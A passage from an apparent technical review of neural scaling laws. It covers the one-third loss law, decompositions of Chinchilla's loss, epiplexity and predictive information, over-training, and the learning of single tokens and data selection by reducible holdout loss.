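The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores. With two tokens, a gap of 2 gives the higher-scoring one a probability of 0.88, and a gap of 7 gives it 0.999. In text, a few continuations are often far more likely than all the others. To match such a peaked distribution, the model needs large gaps and therefore large scores.

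Let z be the typical size of the scores. Suppose that the model already ranks the tokens correctly, so that z only has to grow. The one-third law then follows in three steps:

1. In most contexts, the top score is far ahead and the loss is already tiny. The remaining loss comes mainly from contexts where the two highest scores are nearly tied, with a gap of about 1 or less. Doubling z doubles every gap, which halves the share of contexts with a near tie. The average loss above the floor is therefore proportional to 1/z.
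2. Training increases z at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss. The slope of 1/z is −1/z², so z grows at a rate proportional to 1/z².
3. It follows that z³ grows in proportion to the summed learning rate τ. Since z grows as τ^(1/3), the loss falls as τ^(−1/3).

Doubling the scores takes eight times as much training and halves the reducible loss. The derivation does not depend on how common the tokens are. Liu and colleagues derive the first step more generally by expanding the loss in powers of 1/z, a method from low-temperature physics.

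The power law applies only while the scores are large but still far smaller than the target distribution requires. Near the target, the loss falls exponentially. If the target distribution is nearly flat, it falls almost exponentially from the start.

Liu and colleagues first tested this on a toy model with 32 inputs, 128 possible outputs and a single layer of 4,096 weights. It learned to copy the probabilities of a fixed network of the same design. When these probabilities were nearly flat, the loss fell almost exponentially, and when they were sharply peaked, it followed a power law. With the best learning rate, the loss fell with an exponent of about 1/3, while the scores grew with an exponent of 0.38. The inputs were random numbers with no power-law structure. The exponent for the loss stayed about the same when they added layers, used inputs with power-law structure, or switched the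 task to recognising handwritten digits.

A network with a small, fixed number of parameters, learning from a source of limited complexity, can have an exponent below 1/2. This is a counterexample to Hutter's conjecture, at least over a limited stretch of training.

Liu and colleagues also tested training with weight decay, a common setting that steadily shrinks the parameters. The scores then stopped growing, but the loss still fell with an exponent of about 1/3. The derivation doesn't cover this case. They attribute the improvement to changes in the direction of the parameters instead of their size, but they explain only informally why the exponent should stay the same.

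### Evidence from full-size models

The law applies to language models only if real next-token distributions are peaked enough. Liu and colleagues took the Chinchilla estimate of the irreducible loss, 1.69 nats, as an upper limit on the entropy of the next token. If the scores were normally distributed, they would need a typical size of at least 6.87 to reach an entropy that low, which is above the value of about 4.55 where the power law should begin.

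They then measured the loss of Pythia models at many points in training and fitted a constant plus a power law in τ to each model's loss. The fitted exponents were very close to 1/3. After they subtracted each model's constant, the curves for different model sizes nearly coincided. Models from the OLMo family gave similar results. The power law did not fit the early part of training, probably because the models' predictions were not yet peaked.

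There are two reasons to be cautious about the close match. Each fit has its own free constant, and a small error in that constant changes the exponent. The formula also leaves out the extra fall in loss from lowering the learning rate. Tissue and colleagues' fit, which includes that effect, has an exponent of 0.55, but it also depends on a fitted constant.

Some of the supporting evidence from older studies is indirect. Liu and colleagues count exponents of 0.30 and 0.36 from Hestness and colleagues as early signs of the law, but these exponents describe how the share of tokens that translation models got wrong falls, while the derivation concerns cross-entropy.

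### Power laws from data that contains none

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* tests more directly whether the data has to contain a power law for the loss to follow one. Barkeshli and colleagues generated sequences by random walks on a graph, which is a set of points joined by lines. Each point represents a token, and each step moves to a random neighbour of the current point. The main graph had 8,192 points and 53,292 randomly placed lines, an average of 13 neighbours per point. The walks visited all points about equally often, and correlations faded exponentially along the walk, so the data contained no power law.

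The loss of two-layer transformers trained on these walks still followed a power law. For data, the average exponent was 0.75, and the power-law fits had about 1/24 the squared error of the best exponential fits. Results were qualitatively similar for a graph in which the number of neighbours did follow a power law.

This is consistent with Hutter's result that equally common items give an exponential curve, because that result assumes that seeing an item once is enough to learn it. On a random walk, the model has to estimate probabilities, and its estimates keep improving with more observations. As described earlier, even a learner that only counts transitions has an excess loss that falls as 1/D. Why the transformer's exponent is 0.75 rather than 1 remains unexplained.

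Barkeshli and colleagues also measured the exponents for the four kinds of text whose floors they had compared, from the simplest artificial text to real web text. The exponent for model size fell from about 0.98 for the simplest text to about 0.5 for real text, but the exponent for data stayed at about 0.5 for all four.

These results support parts of both accounts. A loss curve can follow a power law when the data does not, and the data exponent barely changes across four kinds of text, as expected if it came from the network. But its value is closer to 1/2 than to 1/3, and it rises to 0.75 on random graphs. In those graphs, the neighbours of a point are only 13 of 8,192 tokens, so the target distributions are also concentrated on a few outcomes. The exponents aren't strictly comparable, because Barkeshli and colleagues measured loss against tokens, whereas the one-third law uses the summed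 learning rate. Still, the results make it hard to argue that one exponent fits every dataset.

### Are the exponents fixed?

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, propose that current language models all share the same exponents. Their hypothesis is that changes in the data or in details of the architecture affect only the coefficients. The full formula is

L = L₀ + c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ

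Here m is the width of the network (how many numbers represent each token inside it) and ℓ is the number of layers. The width term reflects interference between concepts, because a model stores more of them than it has dimensions. The depth term is based on the assumption that layers make similar corrections whose errors partly cancel out, so more layers give a better average.

If batch size and learning rate stay the same, τ is proportional to D, and the first term becomes a data term with β = 1/3. At the best ratio of width to depth, the other two terms combine into a capacity term with α = 1/3. The reducible loss then falls as compute to the power −1/6. When compute is divided optimally, half of the reducible loss comes from unfinished training, a third from limited width and a sixth from limited depth. Liu and Gore infer that the number of training steps limits pre-training more than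 the amount of data does.

With the exponents held at their theoretical values, the formula fits the Pythia models, the reconstructed Chinchilla runs and an independent set of models called Farseer. For Chinchilla, Liu and Gore left out the runs with the least training, arguing that the formula holds only for well-trained models. These fits show that the hypothesis is possible but do little to rule out others, because very different sets of constants can match the same runs.

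Liu and Gore also point out that the published values of β for Chinchilla, 0.28 and 0.37, are both close to 1/3. Both values come from the same experiments, but the analysis that produced 0.28 contains a fitting error. The corrected value, 0.37, is about 1.6 standard errors above 1/3, which is compatible with the hypothesis. Barkeshli and colleagues' separate fits for each Chinchilla model size are harder to reconcile with it, because their exponents vary widely.

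### Why the predictions differ

The two families predict very different returns from more training. With the exponents that Cagnetta and colleagues predict, halving the reducible loss takes 42 times as much text for TinyStories and about 140 times for WikiText. With an exponent of 1/3, it takes 8 times as much training.

Part of this gap comes from how the exponents are measured. Cagnetta and colleagues compare their prediction with the slope of the whole loss, whereas Liu and colleagues first subtract a fitted constant, the loss floor. Without that subtraction, a true exponent of 1/3 would look like 0.185 where the floor made up about 44% of the loss. Cagnetta and colleagues also fitted γ without subtracting a floor, so subtracting one would probably raise both their prediction and their measurement.

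The two groups also studied different curves. Cagnetta and colleagues gave each model a fixed amount of text and made sure that neither model size nor training time limited its performance. Liu and colleagues followed models through a single training run, in which the number of steps and the amount of text seen increase together. A model could in principle have one exponent for how much it can learn from a fixed amount of text and another for how fast it learns it.

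The two mechanisms could also operate at different stages of the same run. Liu and Gore associate the data-based accounts with models that are only weakly nonlinear. Early in training, when scores are small, softmax is close to linear, so the distribution of patterns in the text might determine how fast the loss falls at first. The one-third law would apply once predictions become peaked. This would explain why the early part of the Pythia curves doesn't fit that law, but no published fit yet separates the two stages.

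The clearest test would be to change the text and see whether the exponent changes. Cagnetta and colleagues' theory predicts that it should, but the two predicted exponents differ by only about 1.6 times their combined uncertainty. Datasets that differ more in γ and β′ would provide a better test.

### Rare patterns or slow optimisation

If the data-based accounts are right, a trained model's reducible loss comes mostly from things it has rarely or never seen. In the theories of Hutter and of Michaud and colleagues, these are rare facts and skills. In Cagnetta and colleagues' theory, they are connections between distant tokens, which may be present in every document but are too weak to detect without more text. In either case, the model needs more text, because a better training method could not recover information that the text doesn't contain. A typical new example would add little about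 common patterns, but an example of a rare pattern the model hasn't learned could add a lot.

If the one-third law is right, much of the remaining loss comes from familiar material. The model already ranks the best continuation first, but its probabilities are not yet sharp enough, and each training step sharpens them less as they approach their targets. Better optimisation could then lower the loss without new kinds of text. Liu and colleagues suggest looking for training methods that turn the parameters in the right direction faster. Once the direction is right, developers could stop training early and enlarge the scores by hand.

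The simplest version of this picture does not fit finished models. If their scores were merely too small, multiplying them all by a constant would lower the loss immediately. Such scaling stops helping exactly when a model's average uncertainty equals its actual loss. This was nearly true at long contexts for most of the models that Scheibner and colleagues tested. The scores of the Pythia models also stopped growing partway through training, while the loss continued to fall. The remaining error must therefore be mostly in the direction of the scores, and for that case the one-third law has experimental support but no derivation.

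Slow optimisation and rare patterns may also overlap. A rare pattern affects the parameters only in the few batches that contain it, so the model learns it slowly even with an ideal supply of text. In single-pass training, every additional step also brings new text, so the loss curve alone can't show whether the model was short of steps or text.

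## How much learning remains in the average example

The three-term formula estimates how much further training would lower the loss on average, whether a model is short of training steps or of text. For DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, unlimited further training on fresh text would lower the average loss on new text by roughly 0.1 nats per token. Training on just one more token would lower it by only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ nats on average.

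### The three parts of Chinchilla's loss

The values below, in nats per token, come from putting Chinchilla's size and training length into four sets of constants.

| | Published | Published, unrounded | Refit | C4 fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | 1.69 | 1.693 | 1.817 | 1.869 |
| Capacity term | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.081 | 0.078 |
| Data term | 0.163 | 0.142 | 0.075 | 0.077 |
| Total | 1.936 | 1.921 | 1.974 | 2.025 |
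| Gain from doubling the data | 0.029 | 0.025 | 0.017 | 0.017 |

The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues halves the data term, and so halves how much a model can still learn from more text, but it hardly changes the capacity term. Compared individually, E and β differ highly significantly from their original values, while A, B and α do not.

The C4 fit comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), which used runs that Hoffmann and colleagues had made on a different collection of web text, so the fit's total loss isn't comparable with the others. The fit also assumes that α and β are equal, because Hoffmann and colleagues had found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate on this text.

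A simple argument favours the smaller data term. At the best split of a training budget, moving 1% of it from parameters to tokens should make no difference. The extra data lowers the data term by β%, and the lost parameters raise the capacity term by α%, so

α × capacity term = β × data term

The refit gives 0.028 on both sides for Chinchilla. The unrounded original gives 0.029 on the left and 0.041 on the right, which would mean that Chinchilla had too many parameters and too little text. But Hoffmann and colleagues' two other methods, which don't estimate E, put the best split between parameters and text close to Chinchilla's. If they are right and the capacity term is about 0.08, the data term must also be about 0.08. For Gopher's training budget, the C4 fit also puts the best split close to Chinchilla's, at 70 billion parameters and 1.37 trillion tokens.

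The refit's data term is still uncertain because the estimate of E has a standard error of 0.03 nats, 40% of the data term. The capacity term looks more secure. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the parameter counts reported for the Chinchilla experiments don't match the standard formula. For example, the original table lists one model at 163 million parameters, but the formula gives 152 million. But a 7% error in a model's size changes its capacity term by only about 2.4%, or 0.002 nats for Chinchilla.

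### How the refit changes a well-known argument

In *chinchilla's wild implications* (2022), the blogger nostalgebraist drew attention to the original decomposition and argued that data had become the main constraint on language models. In the blogger's view, having to build very large models because text had run out would be a great loss compared with what more text could have achieved. The blogger also complained that the literature was too vague to show whether general text was running out, and described the supply of specialised text, such as code, as tiny.

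The published constants strongly support training on more data. Doubling Chinchilla's training text would lower its loss by 0.029 nats, while doubling its parameters would lower it by 0.018. Even an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have a loss of 1.941, slightly worse than Chinchilla's 1.936.

The refit reverses that last comparison. The infinitely large model would have a loss of 1.949, better than Chinchilla's 1.974. Just restoring the digits lost in rounding is enough to reverse it, with losses of 1.914 and 1.921 respectively. Under the refit, doubling the text and doubling the parameters would each lower the loss by 0.017 nats. Gopher, with about one token per parameter, had far too little text, so the advice to train on more data was right for the models of the time. The case for it was weaker for models that already had 20 tokens per parameter.

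E cancels from all these comparisons, so only the change in the capacity and data terms matters.

*Will we run out of data?* (2022), by researchers at Epoch AI, argues that public human-written text cannot sustain scaling beyond this decade. It considers synthetic data and transfer learning from data-rich fields as ways around the limit.

### Most of the loss on new text is irreducible

Suppose Chinchilla processes a new 1,000-token passage typical of its training text. According to the refit, its total loss is about 1,974 nats, of which 1,817 are irreducible, 81 are due to the model's size and 75 are due to its limited training. More text of the same kind could therefore remove less than 4% of the loss. With the published constants, the figure is 8%.

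Removing the entire data term would multiply the geometric mean probability of the correct token by e^0.075, or about 1.08. A mean of 0.14, for example, would rise to about 0.15. The change could be much larger for some tokens and zero for others.

So a high loss on a new example is weak evidence that the model has much to learn from it. The fitted floor is uncertain, but the refit would have to be badly wrong for the data term to make up most of the loss.

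The 75 nats measure how far the model's probabilities are from the best that a model of its size could give. The passage alone isn't enough to correct those probabilities, which requires evidence from many other texts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "chocolate" follows "I really like" half the time and a model gives it a probability of 0.45. If the model divides the remaining probability correctly among the other words, its excess loss in this context is only 0.005 nats. One more sentence with "chocolate" is only weak evidence that 0.45 is too low, because such sentences would be common either way. It takes about 400 sentences containing "I really like" for the difference between 0.45 and 0.5 to be twice the standard error.

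### The gain from one more token

Each additional token removes a fraction β/D of the data term. For Chinchilla under the refit, the gains add up as follows:

| Additional text | Share of data term removed | Fall in average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ | 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 14 billion tokens (1%) | 0.4% | 0.0003 |
| 140 billion tokens (10%) | 3.4% | 0.0026 |
| 1.4 trillion tokens (100%) | 22% | 0.017 |

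Even the last of these gains is no larger than the variation of roughly 0.02 nats that Kaplan and colleagues saw between runs with different random seeds, so a single pair of runs could easily fail to show the benefit of 10% more text.

The table gives the gain on other text. A model's loss on the passage it has just trained on can drop much more, because the model may remember some of the passage. This drop reflects memory rather than how well the model predicts new text.

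The gain per token looks negligible because it is an average over everything the model might read. If Chinchilla trained on one more token and then read another 1.4 trillion, the extra training would reduce its total loss over those tokens by 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 1.4 × 10¹², or 0.028 nats. This is a little more than a third of the 0.075 nats that the data term adds to the loss on each token. The same 0.028 nats also appears in a different measure of learning, which adds up what a model has gained over a whole run.

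### The area under the loss curve

The method starts from data compression. A model that predicts the next token well can encode it briefly, because a token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) use a scheme called prequential coding, which lets a sender transmit a trained network along with its training data:

1. The sender and the receiver start with identical untrained networks.
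2. The sender encodes the next piece of training text with the current network. The length of the code is the network's loss on that piece.
3. The receiver decodes the text, and both train their networks on it in exactly the same way. The networks therefore remain identical.
4. At the end, the receiver has both the text and the trained network.

The total length of the message is the sum of all the losses during the run. If the receiver had started with the trained network, the message's length would have been only the final loss times the number of tokens. The difference between the two lengths is an estimate of the information in the trained network. On a plot of loss against tokens, it is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at the final loss.

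For a single pass with a model of fixed size, the three-term formula gives this area directly. The irreducible loss and the capacity term don't change during the run, so they cancel. The average of 1/u^β over all values of u from 0 to D is 1/(1 − β) times its final value, so the data term averaged over the run is 1/(1 − β) times its value at the end. Subtracting the final value leaves

information absorbed = D × data term × β/(1 − β)

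Finzi and colleagues derive the same expression in different notation. Applying it to Chinchilla gives these estimates, which are calculations from the fitted constants and not measurements of the actual model:

| | Published | Published, unrounded | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nats per training token | 0.063 | 0.057 | 0.043 |
| Total, billions of bits | 128 | 114 | 88 |
| Bits per parameter | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

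With the refit, the full message takes about 509 gigabytes, and the text encoded with the finished network takes 498. The network accounts for the remaining 11 gigabytes, or 2% of the message. Storing 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each would take 140 gigabytes, so by this measure most of that space doesn't hold learned information.

The calculation treats the loss partway through the run as the final loss of a shorter run, but Chinchilla used a cosine schedule, so the area under the real curve was probably larger. The calculation also applies the formula to the start of training, outside the range where it was fitted. The effect of this is limited because the first 5 billion tokens contribute only about 7% of the area under the refit.

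The information absorbed grows as D^(1−β). Its slope is β times the data term, so each new token at the end of Chinchilla's training adds 0.028 nats to the total. Another 1.4 trillion tokens would lower the loss by the same amount if the marginal gain stayed constant, because both figures are that gain multiplied by D.

Training Chinchilla on another 1.4 trillion tokens would lower its loss by only 0.017 nats but increase the information it had absorbed by 55%. The loss curve can therefore look almost flat while the model is still absorbing a lot of information, much of it about patterns that have little effect on the loss on an average token.

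### What an ideal learner would still have to learn

Statistical theory has a benchmark for these numbers, called predictive information. *Predictability, complexity and learning* (Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, 2001) defines it as the amount of information the past of a data stream gives about its future, regardless of the model used.

Let S(N) be the entropy of N observations. It has a part that grows in proportion to N and a remainder that grows more slowly:

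S(N) = S₀N + S₁(N)

S₀ corresponds to the irreducible loss. It is the unpredictability that remains in each new observation even for an observer who has seen everything before it. S₁(N) is the predictive information, which is the information that the first N observations provide about an unlimited future. The excess loss on the next observation is S₁(N + 1) − S₁(N), so the learning curve is the slope of the predictive information, and the area under the curve is the information learned.

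Bialek and colleagues illustrated three kinds of growth in S₁ with simulated chains of a billion magnetic spins, each pointing up or down. In the first chain, neighbouring spins always influenced each other with the same strength. Only the most recent spin helped predict the next, so S₁ stayed constant. In the second, the strength changed at random every 400,000 spins, so an observer had to keep estimating one number, and S₁ grew logarithmically. The third chain also had random influences between distant spins. Longer observation revealed ever weaker influences, and S₁ grew as a power law.

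The logarithmic case gives a simple rule. If K parameters describe the data, S₁ approaches (K/2) ln N nats, and the excess loss after N examples is

K/(2N)

Estimating a coin's bias involves one parameter. After 100 tosses, the expected excess loss is about 0.005 nats, and doubling the number of tosses halves it. This decay exponent of 1 is much larger than those of language models.

For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, K/(2N) is 0.025 nats. The data term is three times as large in the refit and 6.5 times as large in the published fit. Poor optimisation may not explain the whole gap, because the rule's assumptions do not hold for Chinchilla. The rule assumes that some setting of the K parameters describes the data exactly, but no setting of Chinchilla's parameters reproduces human text. It also assumes that the learner weighs up every possible setting, whereas training follows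 one path through them. Neighbouring tokens are also far from being independent examples.

The comparison reverses early in training. After 70 billion tokens, K/(2N) is 0.5 nats, but the refit's data term is only 0.22. The two are equal at around 250 billion tokens. At first the network learns faster than the rule allows for 70 billion unknown numbers, presumably because a much simpler description captures the most common patterns.

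Bialek and colleagues discuss a case like this, in which the number of parameters that matter grows with the amount of data, N, as N^ν. The excess loss then falls as N^(ν−1) instead of 1/N. The refit's exponent corresponds to a ν of 0.634, so the number of parameters that matter would grow by 55% with each doubling of the text. Bialek and colleagues suggest that a system with a huge but finite number of parameters may be better described this way for any realistic amount of data. They also saw a hint in Hilberg's analysis of Shannon's experiments that language belongs to the power-law class, although that evidence concerns longer contexts, not more training.

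Their measure differs from the area in the previous calculation because it uses the ideal loss as the baseline, not the final loss. If we take Chinchilla's saturation loss as the ideal for its size, the area becomes 0.119 nats per token, or 3.4 bits per parameter. This is 1/β, or about 2.7, times the earlier area, so an estimate in bits per parameter means little unless we know the baseline.

In all three cases, the share of information that is predictive approaches zero as the data grows. Bialek and colleagues call this a law of diminishing returns.

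### Epiplexity

Predictive information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Finzi and colleagues wanted a measure for observers with limited computing power, such as neural networks. For example, an observer with unlimited computing power could recover the pattern behind an encrypted message, but the message looks like noise to any practical observer.

They consider all programs that can assign probabilities to the data within a given amount of computation, and choose the one that minimises

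length of the program + expected length of the data encoded with it

The length of the chosen program is the epiplexity, a measure of the structure that the observer can learn. The length of the encoded data is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random. Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use a neural network and estimate the program's length from how the network was trained. Their simpler estimate is the area under the loss curve.

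Experiments with cellular automata show why the final loss alone is not enough. A cellular automaton is a row of cells that repeatedly changes according to a fixed rule. The researchers gave language models a random row of 64 cells and had them predict its state after 48 steps:

- Rule 15 produces simple, repeating patterns. The loss soon reached its minimum, and both entropy and epiplexity were low.
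- Rule 30 produces patterns that look random. The loss never improved, so the entropy was high and the epiplexity was low.
- Rule 54 produces moving structures that collide. The loss fell slowly for a long time, and the epiplexity was high.

A flat loss curve can therefore mean that there was little to learn or that the model could not learn what was there. A slow, steady decline is a sign of rich structure in the data. Likewise, in the closed formula, a smaller β generally gives a higher epiplexity for large datasets, because the model keeps absorbing information for longer.

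In a more practical example, Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess records that listed either the moves followed by the final position, or the final position followed by the moves. The second order gave a higher loss but also a higher epiplexity. After further training, models that had learned from the second order solved chess puzzles about as well as those that had learned from the first, and were clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

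The area under the curve is a rough estimate. It is the difference between two upper bounds, which is not itself a bound, and a program of the estimated length might not run within the time limit. Finzi and colleagues therefore also use a stricter method, requential coding, in which a student network trains on text generated by a teacher network and the code only has to cover the difference between their predictions. Requential coding is usually 2 to 10 times slower, and the simpler method typically gives an estimate several times larger. The 1.3 bits per parameter for Chinchilla may therefore be several times too high as an estimate of epiplexity, even if the fitted constants are correct.

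The two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order. In a comparison of web text, chess games and small images, the text had the highest epiplexity. The images contained the most information overall, but more than 99% of it was random detail in the pixels. Even for text, epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the total information, in line with the 2% for Chinchilla. Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee good results on any particular task, because the structure a model learned may be irrelevant to that task.

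### Training far beyond 20 tokens per parameter

In a summary of its study of text supply, Epoch AI says the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 was trained on about 10 times the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter, and estimates that up to 100 times could make economic sense. Under the refit, a model of Chinchilla's size trained on 15 trillion tokens would have a data term of only 0.032 nats and a capacity term of 0.081 nats. Unlimited further text could therefore lower its loss by less than half as much as an unlimited increase in size.

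This conclusion holds only if the data term keeps shrinking at the same rate far beyond 20 tokens per parameter. *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 104 models of 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, trained on three collections of web text. Training used between 5 and 640 tokens per parameter, without repeating any text.

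They grouped the runs by tokens per parameter and plotted the reducible loss of each group against compute on logarithmic axes. Between 20 and 640 tokens per parameter, the lines were nearly parallel. More tokens per parameter shifted the line but left the exponent about the same. The three-term formula predicts this: if D is always M times N, both reducible terms fall as powers of compute that do not depend on M. With α and β equal, the formula becomes

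L = E + (a·M^η + b·M^(−η))·C^(−η)

where C is the training compute, η is half of α, and a and b are constants.

Gadre and colleagues fitted these constants to five small runs. Four used 20 tokens per parameter, and the fifth used 320 with the smallest model. From this fit they accurately predicted the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens, a run that used 300 times as much compute as the five together.

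The largest amount of text in any of the five runs was about 8 billion tokens, so the prediction covers a hundredfold increase. Using the refit's constants as a rough guide, the data term would fall from 0.49 to 0.09 nats over that range. If the model had stopped learning from additional text before the end, the prediction would have been obviously wrong. But the capacity term of such a small model is about 0.32 nats, so the test is weaker evidence of exactly how the last 0.09 nats would shrink. Despite the large ratio, 900 billion tokens is also less text than Chinchilla was trained on.

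The choice of models may also have made the extrapolation more accurate. The team searched 435 small configurations, left out a group that had done better than the general trend, and kept four that followed it closely. This is reasonable when the aim is a reliable forecast, but runs chosen less carefully might extrapolate less well.

Gadre and colleagues also found that the error rate, averaged over 17 tests, fell exponentially as the loss decreased. They used this relationship to predict the average error of their 6.9-billion-parameter model to within one percentage point, from experiments with a twentieth of the compute. Error on individual tests was harder to predict. A 0.017-nat fall in loss may therefore improve average performance predictably without improving a particular skill.

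Other tests of the formula have gone less well. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that it describes the Chinchilla runs well when fitted to all of them. When it was fitted only to the runs that used less compute, and the largest test run used 50 times the largest compute budget in the fit, its predictions were poor, and they got worse as the gap grew. Gadre and colleagues extrapolated successfully across a larger gap, but they had chosen their configurations for extrapolation, included an over-trained run in the fit and had one fewer constant to fit because they set α equal to β.

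*Skaling* (2026) tests extrapolation to larger models separately from extrapolation to more data. On the Farseer models, the three-term formula's error was 0.77 within the fitted range, 1.48 for larger models and 1.98 for more data. A formula that lets model size and data interact, as Kaplan and colleagues' did, reduced these errors to 0.41, 0.47 and 0.88. For the runs furthest from the fitted range, however, its error was 2.32, only slightly below the three-term formula's 2.46.

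If large models learn more from each token than small ones, a three-term fit dominated by small models will overestimate how much a large model can still learn from data. Chinchilla has more than four times as many parameters as the largest model used in either of its fits.

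## Which examples still have something to teach

The data term is an average over all tokens. For Chinchilla, the refit puts it at 0.075 nats. That could mean that the loss on every token can still fall by 0.075 nats, or that the loss on one token in 40 can fall by 3 nats and the loss on the others can't fall at all. Studies that follow single tokens through training find something closer to the second case. At any one time, only a minority of tokens are improving much. Many of the rest are already easy to predict, and some never become predictable.

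### Following single tokens through training

Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, measured how well six of Meta's OPT models, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, predicted individual tokens at different points in training. They used saved copies of each model to calculate the perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) of each token in a sample of held-out text. They then fitted a straight line to each token's values and sorted the tokens into those that were still improving, getting worse, or flat.

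As training went on, the flat group grew and the other two shrank. Flat tokens were mainly prepositions, determiners and punctuation marks. Xia and colleagues describe them as already learned, but their test measures only the trend in loss, so a token whose loss stayed high would also count as flat. For about 40% of tokens, the loss fluctuated too much to fit any group.

Models of every size learned tokens in much the same order. Tokens that were flat after a tenth of the 1.3-billion-parameter model's training were also flat in larger models, while tokens that were flat in the largest model were still improving in smaller ones. Models of different sizes also made similar predictions when their overall perplexity was the same. A larger model therefore seems to learn what a smaller one learns, and then more. For some tokens, predictions got steadily worse in a small model but eventually improved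 in larger ones after first getting worse.

In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) report what share of tokens belongs to each kind. They trained TinyLlama, a finished model with 1.1 billion parameters, on another 15 billion tokens from mathematical web pages. After every billion training tokens, they measured its loss on about 320,000 held-out tokens.

| Loss during the extra training | Share of tokens |
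|---|---|
| Low throughout | 51% |
| High, then falling | 26% |
| Low, then rising | 12% |
| High throughout | 11% |

These shares would differ in a run from scratch, because TinyLlama had already been trained on general text and was now being trained on a new subject. Lin and colleagues think the persistently high losses probably come from inherent unpredictability, though some of those tokens may be too hard for a model of this size. Many losses in the first and last groups kept fluctuating instead of settling.

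In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens. Each curve has a high plateau, a drop and a lower plateau. They took the midpoint of the drop as the token's learning time. Each token's loss dropped at about the same time in runs with different random seeds, so the timing depends mainly on the text.

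When Wang and colleagues lined the tokens up by learning time, the drops in loss had nearly the same shape. Most tokens were learned early, and the number learned at later times fell roughly as a power law. They then gave every token the same average drop, so that tokens differed only in when they were learned. This was enough to reproduce the slope of the overall loss curve, which supports the idea that a smooth average can hide many sudden drops. They got the same result in 50 runs with different amounts of text and in 60 runs with models of about 400 million to 6 billion parameters.

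An S-shaped curve has only one drop, so the method can't show whether a token improves in several stages, as most tokens seemed to do when Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes. The method also can't settle where the power law comes from, because in the one-third law, too, a near tie between two tokens adds to the loss only until the gap between their scores is large enough.

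### Why high loss is a poor guide

Picking the examples with the highest loss to speed up training can go wrong, as the three invented tokens in the table illustrate. The reference model in the table was trained on separate, held-out text.

| Text so far | Next token | Model's loss | Reference model's loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States of | America | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
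| The capital of Burkina Faso is | Ouagadougou | 4.00 | 0.50 | 3.50 |
| Your booking code is | 482 | 6.91 | 6.91 | 0.00 |

The booking code has the highest loss, but it is one of 1,000 equally likely numbers, so training can't help a model predict the next one. The name of the capital has a lower loss, and training can remove almost all of it. The difference between the two models' losses identifies the capital, because it is zero for both the familiar phrase and the booking code.

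In *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* (2022), Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues call this difference the reducible holdout loss. It is calculated for a single example and depends on the choice of reference model, unlike the reducible loss in the three-term formula.

The subtraction has a precise justification. The aim is to find the example that would most lower the loss on the held-out text if the model learned it. Training on every candidate to find out would cost far too much. But an ideal learner, which updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, gives the same probability to an example a and a held-out text h in either order:

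p(a) · p(h given a) = p(h) · p(a given h)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

loss on h − loss on h after learning a = loss on a − loss on a after learning h

The left side measures how much the example helps with the held-out text. The right side gives the same number without training on the example, and requires only a model that has also learned the held-out text.

Real networks are not ideal learners, and Mindermann and colleagues simplify further to save computation. They train their reference model only on the held-out data, not on the examples that the main model has seen, and it can be much smaller than the main model. On a simple digit-recognition task, the simplified ranking had a correlation of 0.51 with the ranking from a procedure that is close to the ideal one but needs more computation.

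Most of their tests used image classification. At each step they drew a large random batch and trained only on the highest-scoring tenth. The table shows the final accuracy for three ways of choosing examples. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and Clothing-1M contains over a million pictures from the web, many with wrong labels.

| Dataset | Random choice | Highest loss | Highest reducible holdout loss |
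|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87% | 90% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 with 10% random labels | 85% | 28% | 91% |
| Clothing-1M | 70% | 65% | 72% |

Choosing examples by high loss did slightly better than random choice on clean CIFAR-10, but it failed badly once some labels were wrong, because mislabeled examples have the highest losses. It also did worse than random choice on two other clean collections of photographs, reaching 42% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 36% on CINIC-10, compared with 54% and 80% for random choice. On Clothing-1M, the new method needed on average 18 times fewer training steps than random choice. It reduced total computation only by a factor of 2.7, including the computation for the reference model, because it has to calculate the loss on ten candidates for each one it trains on.

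The method can also miss rare facts. If the held-out text never mentions Burkina Faso, the reference model's loss on "Ouagadougou" will be high as well, and the difference between the two models' losses will be close to zero. Skipping such facts makes sense if the goal is a lower average loss, since a fact that rarely comes up hardly affects the average. But if the power law comes from rare patterns, these facts make up most of what a well-trained model still has to learn.

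### Selecting tokens for language models

Lin and colleagues applied the same subtraction to single tokens of text. They trained a reference model on 500 million tokens of carefully chosen mathematical text. The main model then read whole web pages, but only the 60% of tokens with the largest difference counted towards its training. After 15 billion tokens, its average accuracy on nine mathematics tests was 38.1%, compared with 21.6% for the same model trained on every token. For a 7-billion-parameter model, using 70% of the tokens raised the average from 55.8% to 66.2%.

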